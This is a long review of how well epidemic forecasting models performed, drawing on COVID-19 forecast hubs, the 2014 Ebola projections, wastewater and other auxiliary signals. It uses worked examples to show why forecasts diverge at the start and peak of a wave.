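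A poor forecast also produces a smaller error in peak weeks, because counts change little from week to week when $R$ is close to 1. A team that predicts 10% growth is only 10% too high if cases stay flat, but 45% too low if they double. The baseline forecast is a flat line, which is nearly correct at peaks. A model's error in peak weeks can therefore be smaller than the baseline's average error across all phases, yet larger than the baseline's error in those same weeks.

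Teams generally forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling, which suggests that they reacted late to both peaks and troughs. Some teams often predicted a fall for weeks in which cases were rising, probably because they made those forecasts before the trough. During the largest waves, the ensemble and other models often predicted rises and falls that were much slower than the actual ones.

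Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub ensemble had better expected scores than the baseline's average in every phase. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, with weights its team set by hand each week. Its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes in all four phases. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it made no forecasts for two of the three surges in which other teams' coverage fell sharply.

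### From four weeks to one

The leaders of the US hub saw these failures as they happened and shortened the official ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to two on 6 September 2021, then to one on 27 September. Reich and colleagues explain that the ensemble's average WIS was still better than the baseline's at every horizon. However, its 95% intervals for cases covered around 90% of outcomes one week ahead and under 80% at three and four weeks, and the failures lasted several weeks at a time during different waves. The organisers settled on their informal coverage rule only after looking at these results, so it was more a summary of the problem than an independent test.

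They also warned that forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for many months and then fail for a sustained period. Before restoring the longer horizons, they wanted to see good forecasts during both the rise and the fall of another wave. CDC stopped posting all case forecasts that December. The German and Polish hub had already limited the default view of its dashboard to two weeks in autumn 2020, because longer-range forecasts depended too much on unknown future restrictions.

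The European hub's forecasts showed a similar decline in its first year. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, scored forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble's median relative WIS for cases worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The forecasts performed well in stable periods but poorly around inflection points, especially at longer horizons. These scores may slightly overstate accuracy because Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts around any data point that authorities later revised by more than 5%.

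They attribute the difference between case and death forecasts partly to the speed of the virus. In COVID-19, the time between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect is typically under a week, so a four-week case forecast covers at least four rounds of infection. If a forecaster overestimates $R$ by 10%, the forecast is 10% too high after one round and 46% too high after four. Deaths lag behind infections by a longer and more variable time, which smooths out sudden changes, and forecasters can use recent case counts to predict deaths. Case forecasters had no equally dependable early signal.

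Karlen-pypm, an entry in the US hub, used current data on which variants were circulating. According to Reich and colleagues, it predicted upswings in cases fairly accurately but then often forecast far too many cases near the peak. This makes sense, because the spread of a more transmissible variant is a reason to expect faster growth but doesn't indicate when immunity or changes in behaviour will end it. By contrast, digital surveillance data improved case forecasts modestly in stable periods but often stopped helping when cases rose quickly.

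### Which kinds of model did well

Lopez and colleagues declined to attribute accuracy to modelling approach because the teams described their methods briefly and in varying detail, and many changed them during the study. Even for LNQ-ens1, Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its lead came from a component model, a data set, the hand weighting or something else.

Six entries beat the baseline both nationally and at the state level. Two were LNQ-ens1 and the hub ensemble. Another two were compartment models, Columbia University's CU-select and USC-SIkJalpha, whose team estimates the rates by linear regression. The fifth, LANL-GrowthRate from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates susceptible and infectious people with a growth rate that its team re-estimates at each run. The sixth, Microsoft's DeepSTIA, is a neural network. None of the six is an ARIMA model or an S-shaped growth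 curve.

However, transmission models did not succeed consistently. CU-select, COVIDAnalytics-DELPHI and UCLA-SuEIR were the three entries that assumed behaviour would change during the forecast period. The last two, both SEIR variants, are not among the six.

Several of these models were also used in the German and Polish study, which covered a sharp change of trend in each country. Thirteen teams contributed forecasts between 12 October and 19 December 2020, and most of the models covered the whole period. The second wave was growing in both countries at the start. Cases in Poland peaked in mid-November and then fell, while cases in Germany levelled off in November and rose again in December.

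The table gives the average WIS of some entries for new cases, divided by the baseline's. The one-week forecasts extended only five days ahead and the two-week forecasts twelve, because teams used data up to Monday to forecast weeks ending on Saturday.

| Model | Type | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epi1Ger | SEIR with undetected cases | 0.44 | 0.82 | no forecasts | no forecasts |
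| DELPHI* | SEIR with changing restrictions | 2.23 | 2.41 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| EpiNow2 | Renewal equation | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| LANL-GrowthRate* | Updated growth rate | 1.80 | 1.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| ITWW-county_repro | Regional reproduction numbers | 2.22 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Exponential smoothing | Time series | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| Median ensemble | Combination | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

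*These teams missed some weeks. For each missed week, the organisers gave them the worst score any other forecast received, so their ratios are pessimistic.

The two SEIR models were at opposite ends of the German results. Epi1Ger was far more accurate than DELPHI, even though DELPHI was one of the few entries that anticipated policy changes and Epi1Ger did not explicitly account for restrictions. The gap between these two models is larger than any plausible gap between model families. Exponential smoothing was in the middle one week ahead and slightly worse than the baseline two weeks ahead. No team entered a logistic, Gompertz or Richards curve.

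Accuracy relative to the baseline depended as much on the country as on the model. LANL-GrowthRate and ITWW-county_repro were much worse than the baseline in Germany and better than it in Poland. The baseline's flat forecast happened to suit Germany, where cases were on a plateau for roughly half of the study, and models that extended the October growth made large errors there. In Poland, cases rose and fell too steeply for a flat forecast to do well.

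On 19 October, point forecasts for Germany ranged from a return to the previous weeks' low numbers to exponential growth. Several models correctly identified the rise. A partial lockdown and new testing rules then apparently slowed growth, and cases in the week ending 7 November grew more slowly than almost every model had forecast. Many models, including the ensemble, were still too high in the first half of November, but Epi1Ger and EpiNow2 adjusted more quickly. In Poland, most models forecast too many cases for the week after the peak but were close again a week later.

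The organisers found no clear sign that one type of model did better than another overall. They noticed that growth-rate models were more prone to overshoot after a change in trend, as expected from the earlier example of a renewal forecast near its peak. Earlier collaborative studies of seasonal influenza and dengue had found statistical models slightly more accurate than mechanistic ones. The organisers suggest that mechanistic models may be better suited to a new disease, because there is little past data to learn from. Their own study had at most ten weekly forecasts per model, too few to settle the question.

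### 47 models in Europe

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025), a later and much larger study of the European hub, evaluated 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths from 47 models, made between March 2021 and March 2023. It classified the models as agent-based (simulating individual people), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other. It scored the predictions on the log scale.

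The raw averages differed between types of model, but they are not a fair comparison because teams chose which countries and weeks to forecast, and some were much harder than others. Suppose that statistical and mechanistic models are equally good, with an average error of 0.2 in calm weeks and 0.5 in turbulent ones. If the statistical teams make 80% of their forecasts in calm weeks and the mechanistic teams only 20%, their averages will be 0.26 and 0.44, a difference due entirely to the choice of weeks.

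To correct for this, the study used a regression that adjusted for the country and date, the epidemic situation, the forecast horizon and differences between individual models. After adjustment, little systematic difference remained between the model types. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, but the evidence for this was weak.

The result is good evidence against a large, general advantage for any one type. It is weaker evidence that the types are equally accurate, since 47 models in five categories leave only a few independent examples of some types. The regression also left a lot of the variation unexplained. *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an early draft of the work by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, covered only deaths and found the widest range of performance among mechanistic models. Some beat the hub's ensemble, while others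 had scores up to three times worse.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used the same hub's forecasts for five countries to build many small ensembles, and compared those whose members were all of one type with those that mixed types. Accuracy was similar, particularly with more than two members. If mechanistic and statistical models made very different mistakes, the mixed ensembles should have done better. The single-type groups were small, so mixing may still have a modest benefit.

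The main limitation for turning points is that these are average differences. If mechanistic models were better while cases rose and statistical models were better while cases fell, the two effects could cancel out. The 2025 study adjusts for the epidemic situation but describes its adjustment for such interactions as probably incomplete. There could therefore be a real difference in the first weeks of a wave even though the models differ little on average.

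### Forecasting hospital admissions

Most of the hubs' recent forecasts are for hospital admissions, which depend less than case counts on how many people seek a test. The shift from cases to admissions makes recent results harder to apply to case forecasts. Admissions respond later than cases to a change in transmission, so during the pandemic forecasters could use case counts as an early signal. That signal is probably weaker now that fewer infections lead to a reported test.

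The current US COVID-19 hub collects forecasts of weekly admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, whose retrospective test Bracher and Funk criticised, reports that the hub's best individual models include an autoregressive time-series model, a decision-tree machine-learning model, and a renewal-equation model that estimates the reproduction number. As in the European study, no family of models has clearly outperformed the others.

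Rankings also change from year to year. Influpaint, an entry in CDC's FluSight challenge, forecasts the rest of a flu season using the kind of AI that fills in missing parts of an image. By average WIS, it ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) attributes the improvement to a more mature algorithm. But by relative WIS, the model ranked 11th in 2024–25, with a score of 0.71. Average WIS depends heavily on the largest states and the weeks with the highest counts, so a model can rank first by doing well there.

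That season was also unusual. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, US flu admissions rose late and peaked twice, several weeks apart, with a maximum of more than 50,000 a week in early February 2025. The previous two seasons had peaked in December at under 30,000. A forecaster who relied on their timing would have expected the peak about two months too early. In the first five weeks of the season, JHUAPL-DMD, which extrapolates patterns it finds in recent data, beat both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, historically one of the best FluSight models. Five weeks of one season are too few to show that JHUAPL-DMD is generally better at the start of a wave.

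Underprediction during growth has also persisted. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compared ways of combining the FluSight forecasts for 2023–24. One was a weighted median ensemble, which gave more weight to models that had scored well in the previous six weeks. Between October and December, while national admissions were rising, it forecast more admissions than the unweighted median and was closer to the actual number, which suggests that the unweighted forecast was too low.

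*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* measured how much each model improved or worsened combined COVID-19 forecasts. An experimental growth-rate model made the combined forecasts' scores up to 50% worse around December, as pressure on hospitals approached its peak. According to the paper, this model can behave strangely when the growth rate is close to zero, as it is at a peak. Towards the end of the season, the model was better than average.

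New Zealand is an exception to the move away from forecasting cases. Between May and October 2025, Plank, Young and colleagues forecast both COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead, as they describe in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Most tests took place in hospitals, so case counts were small, peaking at about 28 a day in a country of 5.3 million. The researchers could not estimate from the data what share of infections became reported cases, so they assumed that it stayed constant and modelled only the infections that would eventually be reported. They judge that their real-time analyses performed reasonably well.

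Their model is a renewal equation in which the log of the reproduction number, $\ln R_t$, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 and stays correlated over about 30 days. Without new data, $R_t$ therefore drifts back towards 1 over the following weeks, which reduces the overshoot that holding $R_t$ at its latest value would cause near a peak. The prior puts about 95% of its probability on an $R_t$ between 0.82 and 1.22, which suits a virus to which most people already have some immunity. In the health department's outbreak, where $R$ is at least 1.5, the true value would be at least four standard deviations from the centre of that prior, and forecasts for the coming weeks would tend to be too low.

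## Forecasting at the start of a wave

After four weeks of doubling, the health department's forecast for week 8 can be anywhere from 800 to 12,800 cases, depending on the model. If its counts had been flat, most of the same models would have given similar forecasts. This supports the claim that the choice of method changes the forecast most when a wave is just starting. The evidence suggests that no family of models is reliably right at that stage.

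### Six forecasts for week 8

The table compares forecasts from all three model families with the baseline. The ARIMA forecast uses raw counts, a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant. The SIR forecast is for a city of one million people, nearly all susceptible, that reports one infection in ten. Infected people there stay infectious for ten days. The last column gives the constant weekly growth that would take cases from 800 to the week 8 forecast.

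| Model | Week 5 | Week 8 | Equivalent weekly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 1,000 | 1,175 | 10% |
| Logistic curve, final total 20,000 | 1,291 | 3,425 | 44% |
| SIR | 1,550 | 8,100 | 78% |
| Logistic curve, final total 200,000 | 1,478 | 10,172 | 89% |
| Random walk with drift, logs | 1,600 | 12,800 | 100% |

One week ahead, the highest forecast is twice the lowest. Four weeks ahead it is 16 times the lowest, because the twofold difference compounds each week ($2^4 = 16$). Smaller differences also compound, so growth of 44% a week instead of 10% gives nearly three times as many cases by week 8. Forecasting one week ahead instead of four therefore removes most of the disagreement without a better model.

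The choice of model family matters less than the table suggests. In the earlier examples, different settings within one family changed the week 8 forecast almost elevenfold for ARIMA(1,1,0), about threefold for the logistic curve and nearly twofold for SIR. The department is really choosing how long it expects the doubling to last, which it expresses as a number of susceptible people in an SIR model, a final total in a logistic curve, and a coefficient and a constant in an ARIMA model.

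The next count will only partly show which model is right. If the department reports 1,500 cases in week 5, the baseline and ARIMA forecasts will look far too low, but the SIR model, the larger logistic curve and the drift model will all be within 7% of the count. The SIR model and the larger logistic curve also both forecast about 2,900 cases for week 6, although the SIR epidemic peaks at 12,000 cases a week and the logistic one at nearly three times that.

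### When the counts are flat

Suppose instead that the department had reported 800 cases in each of the four weeks. The baseline, ARIMA and drift forecasts for week 8 would then all be 800, whether fitted to raw counts or logs, because there is no past change to extend. An SIR model with a reproduction number of 1 at the end of week 4 would give about 750, because new infections slowly reduce the number of susceptible people.

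The growth curve is the exception. A logistic curve fitted to the running total (800, 1,600, 2,400, 3,200) levels off at about 4,100 and forecasts only about 50 cases for week 8, again a sixteenfold disagreement. The cause is the restarted running total, which probably also made the growth curves less accurate in the study by Karami and colleagues. The flat series therefore supports the claim only if the forecaster leaves out the growth curve, which clearly does not suit a plateau.

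The start of a wave stands out mainly because counts tend to change fastest then. If cases were halving every week, from 800 down to 100, the baseline would forecast 100 cases four weeks ahead and the drift model 6. The ratio is the same as before, but the gap is only 94 cases, and real epidemics seldom shrink that fast. Growth has usually slowed later in a rise, so the models' forecasts differ by a smaller ratio. In the SIR example, cases rise by 58% in week 8. Extending that growth gives about 50,000 cases in week 12, roughly six times the baseline forecast. The gap in number of cases is larger than it was in week 4, though, so by that measure the choice of model matters more in late growth than at the start.

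### Does any family do best at the start?

If six forecasts differ sixteenfold, most of them must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. The results so far don't identify a single best model family either. Time-series models were the most accurate during fast growth in the simulations by Béchade and colleagues, growth curves were the most accurate three days ahead in the first weeks of national epidemics, and most kinds of US hub teams were least accurate while cases were rising.

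*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* tested an ARIMA model with epimodulation, described earlier, which acts somewhat like a built-in mechanism for ending the wave. The method estimates how strongly to shrink the forecast by checking what would have improved the model's past forecasts. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the estimate stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so until then the forecasts were identical to those of plain ARIMA. By day 140 the estimate had reached 1.01, and the adjusted model then tracked the second wave more closely than plain ARIMA, particularly before the peak.

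A transmission model's mechanism can therefore help at the start of a *later* wave, if that wave slows for the same reasons as the first. In a new epidemic, the forecaster has to get information about the slowdown from another source. Transmission models can also show what might happen if people isolated patients or reduced their contacts. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* considers them ultimately preferable for that reason, but it recommends running a simple growth curve alongside them when there are few observations, and the 2014 Ebola epidemic illustrates why.

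### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published projections of Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They used a compartment model that CDC had built in a spreadsheet, with an average incubation period and an infectious period of about six days each, both taken from earlier outbreaks. The model divided patients into three groups with different risks of infecting others: those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. The latest counts they used to fit the model were from 28 and 29 August, when cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

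The model projected about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. Correcting for underreporting raised the second figure to 1.4 million. Meltzer and colleagues calculated the correction factor of 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds the model predicted would be in use on one day in August with experts' estimates of the actual number.

The projections were close about two weeks ahead but far too high five months ahead. The model gave 2,618 cumulative cases for Liberia on 9 September, when the reported total was 2,407, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone on 13 September, when the reported total was 1,620. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reports just over 28,000 cases in the two countries by November 2015, even with Guinea included, when the epidemic was waning. The January projection was almost 20 times that number.

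Compounding explains how both results could come from one model. The last data came 145 days before 20 January. Over that time, cases multiply by about 150 if they double every 20 days, but by about 56 if they double every 25 days. A small error in the doubling time, or a small change in people's behaviour, has little effect on a forecast after two weeks but a very large effect after five months. Meltzer and colleagues listed this among the limitations and suggested that it might be better to keep projections to about three months, a shorter period than their most quoted figure covered.

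CDC defended the projections as scenarios. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) said they assumed unchanged conditions, and called them "a warning and a call to action". The original paper also included a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or isolated in the community by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. It added that the higher projections would become very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had announced. A later CDC account, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits the worst-case scenarios with helping to prompt a massive global response. This is a good defence of publishing the scenario, since action taken afterwards doesn't disprove a projection that assumed no action.

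Whether action explains the whole gap is less clear. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, studied Liberia, where the original model had projected about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October and the actual number was 6,525. They refitted the model to the later counts and got a good fit with 20% of patients in treatment units, 35% in community care or similar settings, and 45% at home without isolation. In the refitted model, keeping all patients at home without isolation from 23 September added about 9,100 cases.

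But that brings the refitted model's total only to about 15,300, roughly 7,700 short of the original 23,000 cases, even in the scenario where nobody receives this care after 23 September. The calculation also can't confirm that isolation caused the slowdown, because Washington and Meltzer chose the share of patients in each group and each group's transmission risk to make the model match the counts, and included no other explanation for falling transmission.

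There is evidence that the epidemic turned partly for reasons outside the model. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* cites a report from Liberia's national response team that the outbreak had slowed before the larger international response began, probably because people kept their distance, isolated patients and changed their funeral practices. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* notes that transmission slowed while the vast majority of the population was still susceptible.

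Forecasters could hardly have seen the turn in the August data. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, fitted an SEIR model to the counts and found no decline in Liberia's reproduction number by the end of that month. Other projections from the period were much too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* lists one of 40,000 to 170,000 cases for Montserrado, the county that contains the capital, and even the lower figure depended on a much stronger response. Another came from a model whose reproduction number declined over time, but the forecaster had to guess how fast, and the projection still allowed for more than 140,000 cases.

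The growth curve, by contrast, forecast too few cases. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted a logistic curve to 26 daily totals for Liberia, starting on 18 June, and estimated a final size of about 5,000 cases, with a 95% interval of 4,574 to 5,445. The reported total for 31 October was above that interval, perhaps partly because of late reports. The logistic curve was still closer for that date than the transmission model without intervention, at about 1,500 cases too low compared with about 16,500 too high. In Sierra Leone and Guinea, where the outbreak was still growing, the estimated final size kept rising as new data came in.

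A shorter horizon avoided the worst of both problems. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) also used a transmission model, but forecast only six weeks ahead and updated the forecast weekly. By the end of October, Shaman and colleagues were reporting some evidence of slower growth in Liberia.

### Surveys, searches and insurance claims

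If early case counts can't show which forecast to trust, other data might, provided they change before cases do. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) tested five such signals in 306 US hospital regions between June and December 2020. Three measured doctor visits recorded in medical insurance claims. The fourth came from an online survey asking people whether they knew someone nearby who was ill, and the fifth was the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

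An autoregressive model first predicted cases from the counts for the current week and the previous two. Adding signals to it one at a time produced consistent but modest gains. Even the best version improved on the flat baseline's average weighted interval score (WIS) by only about 20% one week ahead and 10% three weeks ahead. Replacing the signals with random noise removed the gain over the plain autoregressive model, so the signals contained real information.

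Most of that information was useful when cases were flat or falling. During rises, two of the claims signals could make forecasts noticeably worse. A plausible reason, suggested by McDonald and colleagues, is that the signals led cases less clearly during rises than at other times. Forecast medians also tended to be too low during rises, with or without a signal.

Only the Google searches improved the average forecast while cases were rising, and that result probably overstates how useful they would have been at the time. The models used only the data available on each forecast date for the other four signals, but they used final values with no delay for the searches. Google published those values at least a week late throughout 2020. Search data were also missing for about two-thirds of the regions on average, and the models treated the missing values as zeros. A faster feed might do as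 well in future, because the delay was not inherent in search data.

McDonald and colleagues repeated their tests with final data for all signals and found that this could overstate accuracy by up to 10%. It also changed which signals looked best. Two claims signals that measured nearly the same thing performed alike on final data, but one did clearly better on the data available at the time because its early values needed less correction.

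### Wastewater

People shed the COVID-19 virus whether or not they take a test, and often before they feel ill, so its concentration in sewage should give early warning of a wave. But the measurements are noisy because they also depend on rainfall, the size of the area each treatment plant serves, and how much virus each infected person sheds.

*EpiFlow* used wastewater data to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia from October 2021 to December 2023. Its main model, a vector autoregression, predicts admissions from the previous two weeks of both admissions and smoothed wastewater levels. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for forecasts four weeks ahead contained the actual admissions.

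| Phase | ARIMA | ARIMA with wastewater | Vector autoregression with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 56% | 43% | 73% |

The improvement in coverage during surges is large, but the intervals still miss a third of outcomes, so they are far too narrow. Coverage also rose by 17 or 18 points in the other two phases, so the benefit was not specific to surges. Adding the same smoothed wastewater signal to ARIMA did not improve coverage in surges and reduced it in the other phases, so some of the gain may come from the form of the vector autoregression rather than from the wastewater data.

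The evidence that wastewater carries an early signal is better. During surges, the wastewater signal mostly led admissions by one to two weeks, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. Wastewater reports sometimes arrive one or two weeks late. When *EpiFlow* simulated this delay, the forecasts got worse but were still more accurate than ARIMA's.

In Germany too, virus levels in wastewater ran up to eight days ahead of hospital admissions and correlated strongly with them, but adding them to models did not significantly improve forecasts one week ahead. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, compared five kinds of model on data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The best was ARIMA without wastewater, with an average error of 4.8%. The researchers smoothed the weekly wastewater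 values over the preceding four weeks, which may have shortened the lead. They were also forecasting a seven-day average of national admissions, a smooth series that is easy to predict from its own past. The errors were averaged over 18 months, so they are a poor guide to accuracy in the few weeks when a wave begins.

Another option is to forecast the wastewater level itself. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) fitted 11 models, each to the latest ten weeks of data, for the United States and four of its regions. Nationally, ARIMA and a smooth-curve model were the most accurate one and two weeks ahead, and an equally weighted combination of three sub-epidemic growth curves was best at three and four weeks. The differences were small, with a WIS at three weeks of 0.56 for the combination and 0.61 for ARIMA. In the South, ARIMA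 had the lowest average error at every horizon.

This result is more favorable to growth curves than most earlier results, but Alhassan and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the start of a wave, and they compared the curves with a straight line instead of a flat forecast. A health department would still have to convert the predicted virus level into cases. The relationship between the two changes with new variants and with how many people seek a test, so it is least certain when a new variant starts a wave.

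All of these wastewater studies cover 2021 or later, when the virus had been circulating for well over a year. The *EpiFlow* analysis found that fitting windows of 10 to 16 weeks worked best, but the department could not provide that much data in week 4 of a new outbreak.

### Matching to simulated outbreaks

The method of analogues finds stretches of past epidemics that resemble the latest counts and uses what came next as the forecast. It has done well for influenza in France, where there is a long record, but a new disease has no record to search. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) instead built a library of simulated outbreaks in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*. They ran SIR models with basic reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2, joined several runs to make multiple waves, added noise, and cut the results into short segments.

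The tested version compares week-to-week changes over the last five weeks of counts with those in 18,387 segments, so the department would have to wait for its week 5 count or shorten the segments. The program then selects the 4,422 closest segments and uses the median of their paths over the next four weeks as the forecast. Nobody has to estimate a transmission rate, a recovery rate or a final total. The method still relies on assumptions about which outbreaks to simulate, and it will give a poor forecast for a wave unlike any in the library.

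The method beat 76% of the models in the US COVID-19 hub by average WIS between August 2020 and March 2023, using only the case data available on each date. It also beat more than half of the ten best models over most evaluation periods. That is impressive for a method with no historical data. However, Murph and colleagues note that they had years to develop it and knew how it performed on the real data, while hub teams worked under pressure during the pandemic.

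The evidence for the start of a wave is much weaker. Scoring began five months into the US epidemic because the hub had not kept earlier versions of the data. The method also did relatively poorly at first, when it missed a dip in cases before October 2020. Murph and colleagues' example forecasts for the first weeks of the pandemic have very wide intervals.

Those intervals come from a negative binomial distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu + \mu^2/\nu$, where a smaller $\nu$ means more uncertainty. The program estimates $\nu$ from its own recent errors, which takes about 11 weeks of data. Before that, the forecaster must choose a value or tune it on simulated outbreaks. With $\nu = 1$, the lowest value the method allows, a forecast of 1,600 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 5,900, which reflects how little anyone knows but is hard to plan around.

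### A procedure for week 4

None of these additions can tell the department in week 4 which of its six forecasts to believe. It can still produce a forecast that is useful and doesn't claim too much:

1. Choose the shortest horizon that is still useful. If opening another testing site takes two weeks, the department should forecast week 6, for which the six models give between 800 and 3,200 cases. That is a fourfold range, compared with sixteenfold for week 8.

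2. Run at least one model from each family, together with the baseline, and publish the results side by side. If a plan works at both 800 and 3,200 cases, the department can go ahead without deciding between the models. If it doesn't, readers need to know that the answer depends on the choice.

3. State how many people the model treats as susceptible, what share of infections it assumes the city reports, and whether behaviour changes. In the SIR example, week 6 has 2,900 cases if nobody changes their behaviour, but about 1,300 if people cut their contacts by a quarter at the end of week 4. Publishing both figures makes clear that the higher one is a scenario, which many readers of the Ebola projections missed.

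4. Make the intervals wide, and don't base them on how well a curve fits four counts. With $\nu = 10$, a forecast of 1,600 cases for week 5 has a 95% interval of about 770 to 2,730, which ranges from no growth to more than a tripling. The value of 10 is a judgement, and the department should replace it with one based on its own forecast errors once it has enough of them. Intervals for week 6 should be wider still.

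5. Set a date for refitting, ideally the day the next weekly count arrives, and write down beforehand what would change the forecast. A count near 1,000 in week 5 would suggest that growth is fading, as in the ARIMA forecast, although the department should first check for late reports. A count near 1,500 would be a reason to stop relying on the two lowest forecasts and to start preparing for about 3,000 cases in week 6.

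## Forecasting the peak and combining models

By week 8 of the SIR example, the health department's weekly count has reached 8,100 and growth has slowed from 100% to 58% a week. A model that extends that growth will be far too high within two weeks. Combining several models lowers this risk, but giving the most weight to those that have forecast best lately tends to favour the models that are about to overshoot.

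### Is it a peak?

The SIR example gives roughly 5,100, 8,100, 10,900, 12,000 and 11,000 cases in weeks 7 to 11. Growth slows from 58% to 35% and then 10% before cases fall by 8%. A forecaster can extend that slowdown, as Farr's law does. At the end of week 9, this method predicts about 12,400 cases for week 10 and 12,000 for week 11, close to the SIR values.

The calculation works because the example has no noise. If the week 8 count had been 10% too high, the same calculation would put the peak in week 9. If it had been 10% too low, growth would seem to be speeding up, and the calculation would not predict a peak.

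A fall in the counts is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. Suppose the department reports 8,000 cases in week 9 instead of 10,900. There are at least four possible explanations:

- *A real peak.* Infections are falling, and hospital admissions should follow after a delay.
- *A slowdown.* People have cut their contacts enough to flatten the curve but not to reverse it. Growth of 5% a week and a decline of 5% a week give 8,400 and 7,600 cases a week later, a difference that reporting noise can hide. After four weeks they give 9,700 and 6,500.
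- *A reporting gap.* If 2,900 reports arrive a week late, week 10 will show 14,900 cases, an apparent jump of 86%. The total for the two weeks is still right, so the department can forecast from that. It can also count cases by the date of the test, leaving out the most recent days, which are always incomplete.
- *A holiday effect.* Some reports come late, as in a reporting gap, but some people never get tested, so the missing cases don't all turn up later. The share of tests that are positive helps here. If it rises from 15% to 20% while the number of tests drops, infections are probably still increasing, although it can also rise because only the sickest people bother to get tested. Holidays change real transmission too, for example by closing schools.

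Holidays have caused large forecast errors. For forecasts dated 28 December 2024, Bracher and Funk report a mean WIS of 73 for the CDC hub's COVID-19 ensemble, two and a half times its season average. A model that had the final data scored 49 on the same date, so unreliable counts probably explain a good part of the gap.

### What makes each forecast turn down

The table shows what must happen before each model forecasts a decline, and when each model would first forecast one in the SIR example with perfect data.

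| Model | Forecasts a decline when | First does so |
|---|---|---|
| SIR | the fitted number of susceptible people is running low | from week 4, if the population and reporting rate are right |
| Logistic curve | growth of the cumulative count has slowed measurably | around week 8 |
| Renewal equation with constant $R_t$ | the estimate of $R_t$ is below 1 | around week 11, later if the estimate averages over a long window |
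| ARIMA(1,1,0), no constant | the last count is below the one before | week 11 |
| Random walk with drift over three weeks | the last count is below the one three weeks earlier | week 12 |

Models that forecast a downturn early do so on less evidence, so they also give more false alarms. Extending the line through the growth rates of weeks 7 and 8 gives a logistic curve with a final total of about 70,000 cases and a peak in week 10. The true total is about 80,000. If a reporting problem hid 10% of the week 8 cases, the estimated total would drop to 44,000 and the estimated peak would move to week 9. ARIMA would still forecast a rise, because the week 8 count would still be above week 7's. But the false drop to 8,000 in week 9 would immediately turn its forecast downwards.

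An SIR model can also forecast a peak for the wrong reason. Suppose growth slows because people are staying at home. If the forecaster refits the model with a free reporting rate, the fit can attribute the slowdown only to a shortage of susceptible people, so the model forecasts a decline that would continue even if everyone resumed normal contact. If the forecaster fixes the reporting rate instead, the model may keep forecasting growth long after cases have levelled off.

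### Why influenza peaks are easier

Forecasters have had more success with the peaks of seasonal influenza, using SIR models that they update with each week's data. In this method, which comes from weather forecasting, they run a few hundred copies of the model, each with its own transmission rate and susceptible share of the population, and adjust all the copies towards the new observation each week.

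Suppose the copies average 1,000 cases for this week with a standard deviation of 200, and the reported count is 1,300 with a measurement error that also has a standard deviation of 200. The update moves the average halfway, to 1,150. It also corrects unobserved quantities, such as the susceptible share. If copies with 100 more cases tend to have a susceptible share one percentage point higher, raising the cases by 150 raises the susceptible share by 1.5 points. The forecaster then runs every copy to the end of the season and notes when each peaks.

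Shaman and Karspeck (2012), in *Forecasting seasonal outbreaks of influenza*, made retrospective forecasts for New York City's 2003–2008 seasons. They could skilfully predict the peak's timing more than seven weeks ahead. The spread among the copies of their model also indicated how far to trust each prediction.

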